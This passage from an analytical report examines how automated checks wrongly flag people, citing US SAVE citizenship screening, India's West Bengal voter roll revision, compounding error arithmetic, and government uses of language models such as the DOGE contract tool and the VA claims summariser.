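The second error affected Charles Jeter, a state representative in North Carolina. A television station reported that he had voted in both North and South Carolina in 2004. Both registrations were his, but his mother, who still voted in South Carolina, had signed the poll book next to his old entry because of a poll manager's mistake. Mistakes can also happen later, when staff transfer the poll book to the electronic voter file. To look for these, Goel and colleagues compared Philadelphia's poll books with its electronic records for 2010. About 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll book appeared in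 the electronic file as having voted. If that rate held nationally, their estimate would fall from one double vote in 4,000 to about one in 13,000, and an error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. Philadelphia may not be typical, and the comparison could not detect mistakes in the poll book itself, like the one in Jeter's case, so the true number of double votes remains unknown.

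Wrong matches and stale data need different remedies. More identifiers and a higher cut-off prevent wrong matches but don't correct stale data. With a full Social Security number, an agency can be more certain that it has the right person's record, even if that record is out of date.

### SAVE and the voter rolls

The largest recent example of stale data comes from SAVE, the federal citizenship check. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated its use on voter rolls. Before 2025, SAVE was of little use to election officials. They had to pay to look people up one at a time, using an immigration identification number that voters don't give when they register. It also had no records for most citizens born in the US.

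In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship data. The resulting overhaul let officials upload whole voter rolls. It also added Social Security data, so that they could search with a full or partial Social Security number and check millions of US-born citizens for the first time. (A federal judge blocked the overhaul in June 2026, The Texas Tribune reported.)

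SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in Social Security data. This works well for people born in the US. But immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their records still list them as noncitizens unless someone updates them. Several audits found the Social Security Administration's citizenship data outdated or incomplete, particularly for people born abroad.

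If the Social Security record lists someone as a noncitizen, the department searches its other databases. Its immigration records contain some of the most accurate information on who has naturalised, but searching them requires an immigration number, which election officials don't have and the department can't always find. The department therefore wrongly flags a naturalised citizen when it finds the right Social Security record, but that record is out of date and the department misses the newer one that would correct it.

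According to Hanna, states had run at least 67 million registrations through SAVE by May 2026, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which operates the system, reported about 24,000 potential noncitizens among the first 60 million, or 0.04%. A Justice Department official said the same checks had found about 350,000 people who appeared to have died. Nobody has published how many of these flags were correct.

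### What Texas and Missouri did with the flags

Texas uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters to SAVE. In October 2025 its secretary of state, Jane Nelson, announced that the system had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens, about one voter in 6,600. Her office sent the names to the counties without checking them. Counties were supposed to investigate, write to anyone whose citizenship they couldn't confirm, and cancel the registration if no proof arrived within 30 days. Early voting was under way, and the instructions confused many clerks. Some sent letters at once, and others waited for guidance. A few wrote to voters but declined to remove those who didn't answer.

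One of the letters went to Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old college administrator who had come from South Africa as a child and become a citizen at 16, when his parents did. His passport had expired, and his county temporarily cancelled his registration when the new one took longer than 30 days to arrive. "You should know that I'm a citizen, that the passport exists," he told Hanna.

Texas already had information that could have prevented some of these letters. Its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, asks for proof of citizenship from people who register to vote at its offices. Nelson's office didn't check the department's records or tell the counties to. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of their 97 flagged voters had registered at the department's offices, and they confirmed that at least 11 were citizens. Potter County quickly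 cleared three of its nine flagged voters in the same way. All three people flagged in Duval County were citizens.

ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the 177 counties with flagged voters and counted at least 87 wrong flags in 29 of them. In the 97 counties that had checked their flagged voters in some way and supplied data, just over 5% of those voters had turned out to be citizens. This is a minimum, because someone who doesn't answer a letter may still be a citizen. In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens, and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not. The status of the other 58 is unknown, so between 14% and 83% of the county's flags could be wrong.

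Missouri checked only about 6,000 voters, whom it had some reason to suspect were not citizens. In early November 2025, before the state had acted on the results, the federal agency told Missouri and four other states that some of the people flagged were citizens. Missouri used the corrected data to draw up lists for its counties and told local officials to make everyone on them temporarily unable to vote while the state verified the findings.

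The corrected lists were still badly wrong. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received 74 names. The second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from one of her staff, whose initials were on the form. Clerks elsewhere recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. Election officials in the city of St. Louis left everyone's status unchanged on their lawyer's advice. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state house, saying there were better methods.

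By January the department had added passport data to SAVE, and Missouri sent out shorter lists. Boone County's fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's fell from 691 to 133, even though its first list had already been corrected once. Limiting the check to suspicious cases helped less than one might expect, probably because people born abroad are the most likely to look suspicious, and they are also the people whose Social Security records go out of date.

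### The officials' defence

Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs SAVE, accepts that it can't always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He argues that it confirms the citizenship of most voters and leaves the rest for states to resolve. He also denied that the launch was reckless or untested, although his deputy had told activists that his team "tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks". Texas said the secretary of state's office is not an investigative agency and has a duty to keep noncitizens off the roll. Denny Hoskins, Missouri's secretary of state, said no system is completely accurate, and replied "good point" when reporters asked whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the findings.

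The case for a federal check is serious. Most states only ask voters to swear that they are citizens, and earlier attempts to find noncitizens with state data went badly. Texas abandoned one in 2019 after it misidentified thousands of citizens as noncitizens. SAVE cleared more than 99.98% of the Texas roll without requiring those voters to do anything. After the June ruling, the law professor Michael Morley argued that without the added sources, the government can only give states less accurate information. His criticism is fair, since the passport data removed many of Missouri's wrong flags.

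SAVE also found people who should not have been registered. Besides the 14 in Denton County, several clerks found that election staff had registered people who marked on their forms that they were not citizens. Other registrants said they had misunderstood a question when getting a driving licence. Nobody has established whether any of those registered by mistake voted. Finding them is useful, but the government itself made many of these errors, and officials could find the staff mistakes by rereading the forms.

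The claim that SAVE is only a first step is true of the software, but it is harder to accept given how states have used the results. Missouri suspended people based on that first step, and Texas cancelled the registrations of people who did not reply. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, says that voters need only show proof of citizenship to be restored at once, but Nel's case suggests that this can take longer. The federal agency also refers the voters it flags for possible criminal investigation, which can include people flagged by mistake.

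### Choices that reduce these errors

The best protection against wrong matches is a stronger identifier. In the Iowa data, the last four digits of a Social Security number distinguished different people from duplicate records of the same person almost perfectly. Where those digits are missing, an agency should not treat name and birth date as enough to establish a match.

When data may be stale, the agency should check a second source before it flags anyone. That source must contain information that could contradict the first. A second copy of the Social Security file would have repeated its mistakes, whereas passport and driving licence files contain evidence that people supplied later. This check will not clear everyone, because many naturalised citizens have never applied for a passport.

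Dates on status fields would help too. A 2009 entry that someone was not a citizen is weak evidence of their status in 2026, because millions of people have naturalised since. Few people lose citizenship, so a 2009 entry that someone was a citizen is still nearly as reliable as it was then. The same field can therefore be reliable enough to clear a voter but not to flag one. If SAVE returned the date with the status, a clerk could see whether the status predated the voter's naturalisation certificate.

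Finally, the system needs an "unclear" outcome with its own procedure, under which people keep their registration or payment while staff look for better evidence. Broderick's description of SAVE implies such an outcome, because it separates voters whose citizenship the system can confirm from those whose citizenship it can't. But the states received the second group as lists of potential noncitizens, and some acted on that basis. Checking unclear cases need not take much extra work. Texas had 2,724 flags in 177 counties, about 15 per county on average, and staff could have looked up each one in the driving licence files before writing to anybody.

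## How errors accumulate across steps, rules and repeated runs

An error rate usually describes a single comparison. A real run has several steps and often several rules, and many agencies repeat it every month, so errors have more chances to occur. The number of people affected depends largely on whether the errors affect different people each time or the same people repeatedly.

### Across steps

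Suppose a run has five steps, each of which handles 99% of records correctly. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, 95.1% of records (0.99 to the power of five) get through all five steps without an error. The other 4.9% contain at least one error, which is about 490,000 records in a file of 10 million.

If five steps each get 1% of records wrong and their errors are independent, about 4.9% of records will have at least one error. The share would be only slightly higher, at 5%, if no record had two errors, and it would drop to 1% if all five steps failed on the same records. Real runs probably fall somewhere in between, since a long hyphenated name or a name from another script tends to cause trouble at every step. To keep the total down to 1% with independent errors, each step would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

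The process may also have more steps than the agency thinks. When software reads a printed name, every letter is a step. Software that reads 99% of letters correctly will still get at least one letter wrong in 14% of 15-letter names. An agency whose supplier promises a scan that is "99% accurate" should ask whether the figure refers to letters, fields or whole records.

Many of these errors do no harm. A misspelt street in Ruth Hallam's file doesn't matter if the check uses only her National Insurance number. Errors are most dangerous in a check that flags failed matches, as Georgia's voter registration check did. An agency can find the step that adds the most errors by following a few hundred records through the run by hand and counting the errors after each stage.

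### Across rules

Many checks apply several rules and flag anyone who breaks any one of them. If ten rules each wrongly flag 1% of people, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag 9.6%. An official who proposes an eleventh rule will probably test it alone and see only its 1% error rate, not the combined rate.

Innocent people can match several indicators by coincidence, so a system that requires multiple matches can still flag them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows this with a system that watches 1,000 indicators, such as visits to certain places or certain kinds of payment. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

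The chance of matching 15 particular indicators, chosen in advance, is about 3 in 10^35. But the system accepts any 15, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 indicators from 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average (1,000 × 0.005). If λ is that average, the chance of exactly j matches is roughly

e^(−λ) × λ^j / j!

which is the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. Adding up the chances for 15 matches and above gives 0.0226%, or about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

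The model assumes that each indicator is either yes or no, that one match doesn't make another more likely, and that one person's matches are unrelated to anyone else's. The rate need not be 0.5% for every indicator, as long as all the rates are small. The example leaves out the guilty, so it can be used to count false flags but not to estimate how many real cases would be lost by changing the threshold.

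That omission matters because Pollanen then claims that past a critical scale, "failure cannot be prevented through threshold adjustment or algorithmic refinement". His own example suggests otherwise. Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 cuts the false flags from 226 per million to about 0.35, but it also makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find. To see how many it might miss, suppose the city also contains 100 such people, and that they match 20 indicators on average, with the same kind of random variation.

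| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Targets flagged, out of 100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 226 | 90 | 28% |
| 17 | 20 | 78 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 53 | 99% |

The middle row looks like a sensible choice for many purposes. Pollanen partly concedes this in a later remark, where he adds a model of missed cases and finds that precision approaches 100% as the threshold rises.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "failure". He calls a system unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person. By that standard, every check described so far has failed, including some that are plainly worth running. The critical scale is the population at which one false flag becomes likely. It rises with the threshold, from about 4,400 people at a threshold of 15 to 2.9 million at 20.

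His warning is much stronger for a system that collects more data without raising its threshold. Suppose the agency doubles the indicators to 2,000 and keeps the threshold at 15. An innocent person now has ten chance matches on average, and the system flags about 83,000 innocent people per million. Pollanen argues that raising the threshold in step with the data wouldn't help, because the critical population would then have to grow faster than any real population could. This seems backwards, because a larger critical population means fewer false flags in a city that stays the same size. With 2,000 indicators and a threshold of 30, the false flags fall to about 0.25 per million.

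No threshold can restore the original system's performance if the 1,000 new indicators are unrelated to who is a target, because the targets then pick up the same five extra chance matches as everyone else. A threshold of 23, for example, would find 68 of the 100 targets and flag 296 innocent people, which is worse on both counts. An agency should therefore check whether a new data source helps identify targets before adding it, and recalculate its threshold whenever it adds one.

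In real data, indicators are often related. Someone who works beside one suspicious address probably shops near another. Such positive correlation usually makes high counts more common than the formula predicts. Pollanen tested the formula on public US census records for 30,162 people, using 15 indicators such as long working hours or a graduate degree. At thresholds of four to seven indicators, the share flagged was 1.1 to 1.6 times the prediction. He had no data from a working surveillance system, and traits such as having a degree are not realistic grounds for suspicion, so the test mainly checks the arithmetic.

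The same arithmetic magnifies differences between groups. In another of his examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, but police watch one more closely, so its residents match each indicator 2% of the time instead of 0.5%. A system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators would flag about 1,400 people in the less-watched neighbourhood and 32,300 in the other, which is 23 times as many people for a match rate four times as high.

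Raising the threshold increases this ratio. In the census data, the group with the most matches was four times as likely as the group with the fewest to exceed a threshold of three, and 107 times as likely to exceed a threshold of seven. Pollanen correctly concludes that adjusting a common threshold cannot make the outcomes equal. But raising it also reduced the share flagged in the group with the most matches from 70% to 8%, and its members might reasonably care more about that reduction than about the ratio.

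### Across repeated runs

If errors are independent from one run to the next, the share of people wrongly flagged at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the false positive rate. At 0.1% a month for five years, or 60 runs, this comes to 5.8%. If instead the errors come from faulty records that nobody corrects, the system flags the same 0.1% of people every month and never troubles anyone else.

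The monthly statistics would look identical. Both cases produce 60 wrong flags for every 1,000 people over the five years, but those flags fall on about 58 people in the first case and on a single person in the second.

Ruth's arrears in May caused an independent error, since a different group of workers will have an odd payslip in June. A wrong birth date causes a shared error. An agency can tell which kind it has by counting how many people were flagged both this month and last month. If the errors are independent, it can wait for a second flag before acting, and only one person in a million would be wrongly flagged two months running. If the errors are shared, waiting doesn't help, and a caseworker may take the second flag as confirmation of the first. Someone has to correct the record or, as the National Fraud Initiative does, keep the reviewer's finding for the next run. A finding that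 clears someone should lapse when the relevant data change, or it will also protect people who later stop qualifying.

### The 55 million US visa holders

The US State Department told the Associated Press in August 2025 that everyone with a valid US visa, more than 55 million people, was subject to continuous vetting. It said it checked police and immigration records, among other information, for signs that a person was no longer eligible, including overstays, criminal activity and support for terrorism.

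As an illustration only, suppose the department runs one check a month with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The real rate may be higher or lower. The check would produce 55,000 wrong flags a month and 3.3 million in five years. With independent errors, about 3.2 million different people would receive at least one. With shared errors, the same 55,000 people would receive 60 each. A mixture is more plausible. If four-fifths of each month's wrong flags come from permanent faults in the records and the rest are random, the five-year total is about 700,000 people. (All of this treats the 55 million as a fixed group, although visas expire and new people get them.)

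In January 2026 the department said it had revoked more than 100,000 visas since President Trump returned to office, including about 8,000 held by students. It named overstays, drunk driving, assault and theft as leading reasons. The total is about 0.18% of 55 million, but it doesn't measure how accurate the vetting was. Some revocations may have begun with a police report or a consular officer's suspicion, and the announcement didn't include the number of flags or of people flagged by mistake.

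In October 2025, the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the US government over one part of the monitoring. The unions allege that the government uses artificial intelligence and other automated tools to search the social media posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes, and that their members now keep quiet online as a result. The suit is about freedom of speech, and the unions would object even if the software never made a mistake. But speech is also hard to screen repeatedly, because the software can misread a joke or a quotation in any new post and can misread the old posts again on each run.

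### India's electoral roll revision

Errors accumulated in all three ways during India's recent revision of its voter rolls. The Election Commission of India passed old records through several error-prone steps, applied a set of rules to the output, and kept changing the software while officials were acting on the records it flagged.

The exercise, called the Special Intensive Revision, began in the state of Bihar in 2025 and spread that autumn to nine more states and three union territories. In West Bengal, voters had to show that they or a relative had been on the 2002 roll. Those who could were supposed to need no documents. According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, promised that this would shift the burden of proof "from the citizens to the database". The aim was reasonable, and similar to HMRC's wish not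 to make every family reapply for Child Benefit.

Only about 3 million voters in West Bengal turned out to have no link. The Commission then introduced a second check, on people who had already made the link, and called what it found "logical discrepancies". According to the newsroom, it flagged a voter if:

- more than six voters claimed the same ancestor (six or more in some accounts);
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter;
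- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- a relative's name didn't match the 2002 roll; or
- the voter's recorded gender didn't fit their name.

These rules depended on data that had already gone through several processing steps. Most of West Bengal's 2002 rolls existed only on paper, in Bengali. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Commission digitised them, used software to convert them into English, and compared the results with forms that local officials had typed in. A senior state official told the newsroom that nobody had tested the quality of the digitisation, and that he didn't know whether it was 95% or 60% accurate. In a hypothetical case with four such steps, each 95% accurate and with independent errors, 18.5% of the records would be damaged. Damage on that scale could produce a very long list of suspects even if no voter had made a false claim.

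Some of the errors were easy to recognise. Many members of the Oraon community spell their surname Xalxo in English, but the software turned the Bengali spelling into "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. It also flagged voters whose name appeared as Mohammed in one record and Md in the other, or as Chattopadhyay in one and Chatterjee in the other. The economist and Nobel laureate Amartya Sen received a notice because his mother appeared to be less than 15 years older than him. The Wire, an Indian news site, attributes this to the Bengali numeral for 4, which looks like an English 8, so a single misread digit apparently broke a rule about the age gap between parent and child.

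In an internal letter in December 2025, the state's chief electoral office admitted to "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 rolls. The Commission had an earlier warning from Bihar, where it had dropped software for finding duplicate voters. It told the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates had proved not to be duplicates.

### How many voters the software flagged

Accounts differ on how many voters were first flagged in West Bengal, partly because the software kept changing. National Herald's *Bengal SIR* gives 13.6 million, later cut to 9.15 million. The Wire reports 16.3 million, falling to 13.4 million. The Reporters' Collective obtained an internal list from mid-December with 13.1 million, or 17% of the state's voters. The list it obtained for Madhya Pradesh had 23.5 million people, or 41% of the electorate, a share so high that the most likely explanation is a fault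 in the check.

Name mismatches accounted for 5.1 million people on the shorter West Bengal list, more than half the total. Another 2.4 million were on it because six or more voters had named the same father, and the rest had an unlikely age gap with a parent or grandparent. In The Wire's longer list, five of the rules produced 15.2 million flags on 13.4 million people, so some voters were flagged under more than one rule. A badly scanned line can spoil both a father's name and his age, so a single error can produce two flags, which an official might take as stronger evidence than one.

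The Commission defended the rule about large families by citing plainly impossible cases. In one, 310 voters had named the same person as their ancestor, and in another, 389 had. These cases deserved investigation, because a person with no real link could otherwise pass by claiming a stranger's ancestor. But the rule caught far more than these extreme cases. According to The Wire, the Commission told the Supreme Court that seven people had more than 100 voters linked to them, 50 had more than 20, and 8,682 had more than 10.

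The Wire compares those 8,682 people with the 2.36 million voters flagged under the rule and concludes that the truly absurd cases were a tiny share. The comparison is unfair to the Commission because the first figure counts ancestors and the second counts their descendants. Each of the 8,682 had at least 11 voters attached, so they account for at least 95,500 flagged voters, or about 4% of the total. Still, most of the flags came from families of seven to ten, which are large but possible. A threshold above ten would have kept every case the Commission cited and dropped most of the others.

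### Which voters it flagged

The flags were spread unevenly across districts. The Wire found that the large-family rule flagged voters at three times the state average in the mainly Muslim districts of Murshidabad, Malda and Uttar Dinajpur. Across districts, the share of Muslims correlated at 0.80 with the share of voters flagged under this rule (1 would be a perfect correlation). Districts with many members of India's Scheduled Tribes tended to have more flags for young parents (a correlation of 0.64). The Wire points out that early marriage is common there, so a gap of less than 15 years between mother and child can be real. Name mismatches clustered in Muslim districts and in the northern hills, where people may spell the same name Tshering or Shering and use clan names interchangeably.

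District figures can't show which individuals the software flagged. The fact-checking site Alt News digitised the rolls of two Kolkata constituencies and inferred each voter's religion from their full name. Muslims were 39.5% of the voters there but 66.5% of those whose right to vote was under review, so a Muslim was about three times as likely as a Hindu to be under review. Names are an imperfect guide to religion, and two city seats can't represent a whole state, but the pattern matches the district data.

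None of this proves that anyone designed the rules to catch Muslims, since ordinary features of naming and family size, combined with poor transliteration, could have produced much of the gap. The effect on the people flagged was the same either way. A breakdown of the flags by district would have revealed the gap before any notices went out. It would also have shown that the first check, for voters with no link to 2002, flagged only about 2% of people in Murshidabad and Malda but nearly 10% in some areas of Nadia and North 24 Parganas, where many voters belong to the Matua community, a Hindu group. The two checks mainly affected different communities, so adding the second widened the range of communities under suspicion.

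### How officials signed the notices

Under Indian law, the constituency's registration officer decides whether to question a voter. The Commission told the Supreme Court that the software did not generate notices automatically, and that officers signed them "after application of mind". But two officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. Even if five people split 4,000 notices over eight hours, each person would have 36 seconds per notice.

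A senior official in the state office said that an officer would open the Commission's application, see how many notices it had ready for an area and give the command to print them. He said that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree". The officials spoke anonymously, so their accounts are hard to check, but the numbers support them. By 24 January 2026 the state had prepared more than 15 million notices, including those for voters with no link to 2002, and had delivered 9.5 million. Only 3 million people had attended a hearing, and the roll was due in three weeks.

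Officers had little reason to throw out weak flags. The Commission had given them no written rules on what evidence would settle a discrepancy. One local official said he served a notice even when the difference was a single syllable, because he would not take the risk. Another thought half the people summoned in his area could have stayed at home if he had been allowed to choose.

### What the judges found

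On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court took the decisions away from the registration officers, citing a "trust deficit" between the Commission and the state government, and about 700 judicial officers took over. The Indian Express' *Until mid-May, barely 6,000 appeals cleared by Bengal SIR tribunals* reports that they ruled on 6.006 million flagged voters and deleted 2.716 million of them. They kept the other 3.29 million, so at least 55% of the flags that reached a judge were wrong. The deletions amount to 20% of the original 13.6 million flags, and even that figure overstates the software's accuracy if some of the deletions were mistakes.

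Many of them apparently were. In March the Court ordered a system of appeals, and the Commission set up 19 tribunals of retired High Court judges. They began work on 13 April, ten days before the first round of voting in the state election. They restored 1,607 people in time, and the remaining 2.7 million or so could not vote.

The Court upheld the revision itself on 27 May. According to Hindustan Times' *Election Commission acted within powers in SIR exercise, Supreme Court says*, the Court held that the Commission may make a "limited enquiry into citizenship" when deciding who belongs on the roll, but that the Commission's findings don't settle whether someone is a citizen. The ruling establishes that the Commission had the power to hold such an exercise, but not that the software was accurate.

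The appeals say more about accuracy. In September the Commission told the Court that the tribunals had decided 126,194 cases, restoring 113,943 voters and rejecting 8,649 appeals, according to Aaj Tak's *पश्चिम बंगाल SIR*, a report by a Hindi news channel. Deleted voters therefore won about 93% of the time. (Another affidavit from the same week put the number of decided cases at only 102,000, as Financial Express' *5 months on, only 1 lakh of 38 lakh voter appeals disposed* reports. A lakh is 100,000.)

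About 2.22 million of the 2.7 million deleted voters have appealed, and 93% of the first group to be decided succeeded. If all the appeals succeeded at that rate, about 2.1 million deletions would turn out to be wrong. That projection is uncertain, because the tribunals may have begun with the easiest cases and have so far overturned only 4% of all deletions. Still, the 93% success rate is alarming because judges had already looked at every case. Each judicial officer had about 8,600 cases to decide in roughly two months.

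The Commission replies that the number of deletions doesn't show how many of those deleted were eligible. It also rejects the claim that the deletions changed the election result. Critics had listed 31 seats where the winning margin was smaller than the number of voters removed. The Commission is right that this comparison proves little, since some of those voters may have been ineligible and nobody knows how the rest would have voted. Only the appeals can settle how many were eligible, and most are still pending.

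### The position in late 2026

The tribunals had received about 3.83 million appeals by September. National Herald reports that petitioners had told the Court that over 80% came from third parties who wanted other people removed. The share was about 42% according to the Commission's figures, as *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain, 2026) also indicates.

Official data in *West Bengal SIR* (Chatterjee) show that the tribunals had made about 83,000 decisions by 7 August. If the higher September count is correct, they made about 43,000 more in the next six weeks. At that pace, the deleted voters' appeals alone would take more than five years. The Commission has proposed 42 tribunals, which would cut this to about two and a half years if the new ones worked as fast as the old.

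On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first and put off the challenges to people still on the roll, Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR*. It also ordered more tribunals and gave priority to Kolkata, where municipal elections are approaching. The Court heard that more than 200,000 people excluded in the city's municipal area were still waiting for a decision, according to Saxena (2026) in *West Bengal SIR*. The order gives priority to wrongful deletions over wrongful inclusions, which are less serious here, because a wrongly deleted voter loses a vote at every election until a tribunal reaches the case.

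The revision has moved on to other states. In October, *The Electoral Roll Project*, by The Reporters' Collective, reported that the Commission's software in Uttar Pradesh had generated 87,127 forms to delete voters without giving a reason, and that the state's chief electoral officer had acknowledged more than 85,000 of them.

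## Using language models to read records in bulk

The voter checks in India and the US compared fields such as names, birth dates and citizenship codes. A language model can instead read the free text in people's files, and can now read hundreds of thousands of files for a modest sum.

Suppose the regional government that pays Ruth Hallam's heating allowance keeps caseworkers' notes on all 400,000 recipients. It wants to find people who told a caseworker they had moved out of the region but whose claims are still open.

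### Designing the run

The first task is to write the criterion, which goes to the model with every request. An instruction to find people who "may have left" would leave the meaning up to the model. The instruction should specify that the claimant's home must now be outside the region, and that a holiday, a hospital stay or a question about moving doesn't count. Writing this and testing it on real notes takes staff several days, and longer instructions make every request more expensive. But a precise criterion lets reviewers apply the same test as the model, and a flagged person can dispute it.

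The agency then decides how many records to put in each request. If the instructions are 1,500 words long and each file is 500, sending one file at a time means paying for 2,000 words per person. Sending 25 files per request reduces that to 560. But the files in a request can then affect each other's results, and one garbled reply can ruin the results for all 25.

The money saved by putting several records in one request may not matter much. Many providers process large queues of separate requests at a discount. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) used such a service to run 7,605 texts through OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one per request, at an estimated cost of $14.13. At that price, 400,000 texts would cost about $740. Case files are longer than Hilbig's texts and would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of reviewing the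 flags.

Software should check the length of each file before sending it to the model, because a system that silently cuts off the end of a long file may discard a page that matters. Staff can split a long file into parts, but each extra part, like each extra rule, is another chance for a wrong flag.

The model's reply should follow a fixed form. Here it might contain the record number, one of three answers ("moved", "not moved" or "insufficient evidence"), the passage that supports the answer, and the date of the note. Software can then count the answers and reject replies that don't follow the form, though a reply that does can still be wrong.

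The "insufficient evidence" option lets the model avoid guessing when a file is blank or ambiguous. Staff then have to spend time reviewing those files, and the option protects people only if the agency doesn't treat the answer as a flag.

Quoting the passage makes each reply slightly longer but review much faster. Software can also reject any quotation whose exact words aren't in the file, which catches invented evidence. It won't catch a real quotation that the model has misread, such as a note that Ruth's sister has moved to Spain, which the model takes to mean that Ruth has moved.

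Some replies will not follow the required format. When Hilbig sent one text at a time, 95 of 147,825 replies (0.064%) were unusable. At that rate, about 260 of the 400,000 files would get an unusable reply. With ten texts in a prompt, most combinations of model and task still worked, but one model returned unusable answers for 72% of the texts in one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% of the grouped texts in another.

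When a reply doesn't follow the required format, the usual remedy is to send the request again, perhaps up to three times, and then pass the file to a person. The software should retry only these replies. If staff also rerun answers that surprise them, they will gradually steer the results towards what they expected. The agency should include failed files in its error figures, since they are probably the longest and oddest ones.

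### Three American cases

Three US government tools show what happens without these precautions, though none was used for batch vetting of people in the strict sense. One reviewed contracts, and the other two processed applications.

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program that used OpenAI models to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and the list, and published its findings that June.

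The tool's faults are not in dispute, because reporters could inspect the code and Lavingia acknowledged many of them. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct amounts were in public databases, and sorting the list by value would have revealed the repeated figure.

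Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't define several key terms. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model returned "not found" in every field but still labelled the contract munchable, because it found no evidence of clinical support. An "insufficient evidence" answer would have sent the contract to a person. ProPublica also found that the instructions corrected past errors only for contracts the model had failed to flag. A team that corrects only missed cases will tend to raise the false positive rate without noticing.

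It is much less clear what harm the tool did. Reporters found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all. Neither figure is proof that the department cancelled anything because of the tool. Lavingia said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He says that people reviewed every contract before termination and that staff corrected the wrong values. The department also says its employees carried out multiple reviews. Some employees complained of having only hours to defend a contract, but that was before Lavingia arrived.

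The evidence about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is weaker, because it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to NBC News. According to Police1's retelling, *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained*, an AI tool was supposed to identify recruits with police experience, who take a four-week online course instead of eight weeks of training in person. The officials said it accepted CVs containing the word "officer", including those of compliance officers and of people who hoped to become ICE officers. ICE reportedly noticed the error in autumn 2025, began reviewing CVs by hand and recalled the recruits for proper training. The number affected is unknown, and the Department of Homeland Security had not commented.

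Wilkins, in *ICE's AI Tool Has Been a Complete Disaster*, calls the tool a large language model. Police1 calls it only an AI tool, and a plain keyword search could have made the same mistake. If the officials are right, asking for the employer, job title and dates of any police work would have prevented most of the errors. The mistake got the recruits into the job sooner, so they had little reason to complain, and an agency can't count on complaints to reveal errors of this kind.

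The third tool, Automated Decision Support, helps the Department of Veterans Affairs process disability claims. It collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary for the employee who rates the claim. Nobody has shown that it uses a language model. The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, linked the tool to a surge in mistakes in an investigation published by KSL. The department recorded about 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before it began using the tool, and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026.

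That is nearly a fivefold rise in the number of recorded errors, not in the error rate. The department records these errors only when a veteran appeals, and it says that appeals of this type quadrupled between 2020 and 2026, which could account for most of the increase. But reviewers also sent back 35% of the decisions they examined in 2026, up from 23% in 2021. More appeals don't by themselves explain a higher share, although the kinds of cases that veterans appeal may have changed.

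The department denies that the tool causes errors. An official told Congress that decisions on individual conditions were close to 94% accurate, the best score in two years. But employees at regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses details. In one 2025 appeal, the judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's records. So the tool does make mistakes, but the published figures don't separate them from staff mistakes. The department could largely settle whether the tool causes errors in decisions by comparing error rates for similar claims processed with and without it.

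### How accurate current models are

Lavingia's tool is a poor guide to what models can do now, because he had to use an older model that the department had already paid for. In May 2026 Hilbig tested nine newer models on 34 political science tasks, such as deciding what position a text takes, with up to 500 texts per task. Hilbig scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.668 and GPT-5.5 0.660. The best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.648.

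The commercial models' average score fell from 0.70 on simple tasks to 0.57 on tasks with many categories or several answers per text. Every disagreement with the human labels counts as an error, though some of those labels are debatable. Even so, the scores are far too low for an agency to act on a model's label without reading the file.

Screening research literature is closer to batch vetting, because someone has to find a few relevant papers among thousands. A model can find most of them and still wrongly flag many others. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), a model with extra training for the task screened 8,277 records with 91% recall and 2.7% precision. The published rates imply that it found 31 of 34 relevant papers and wrongly flagged about 1,120 others. It still agreed with the human screener on 86% of the records.

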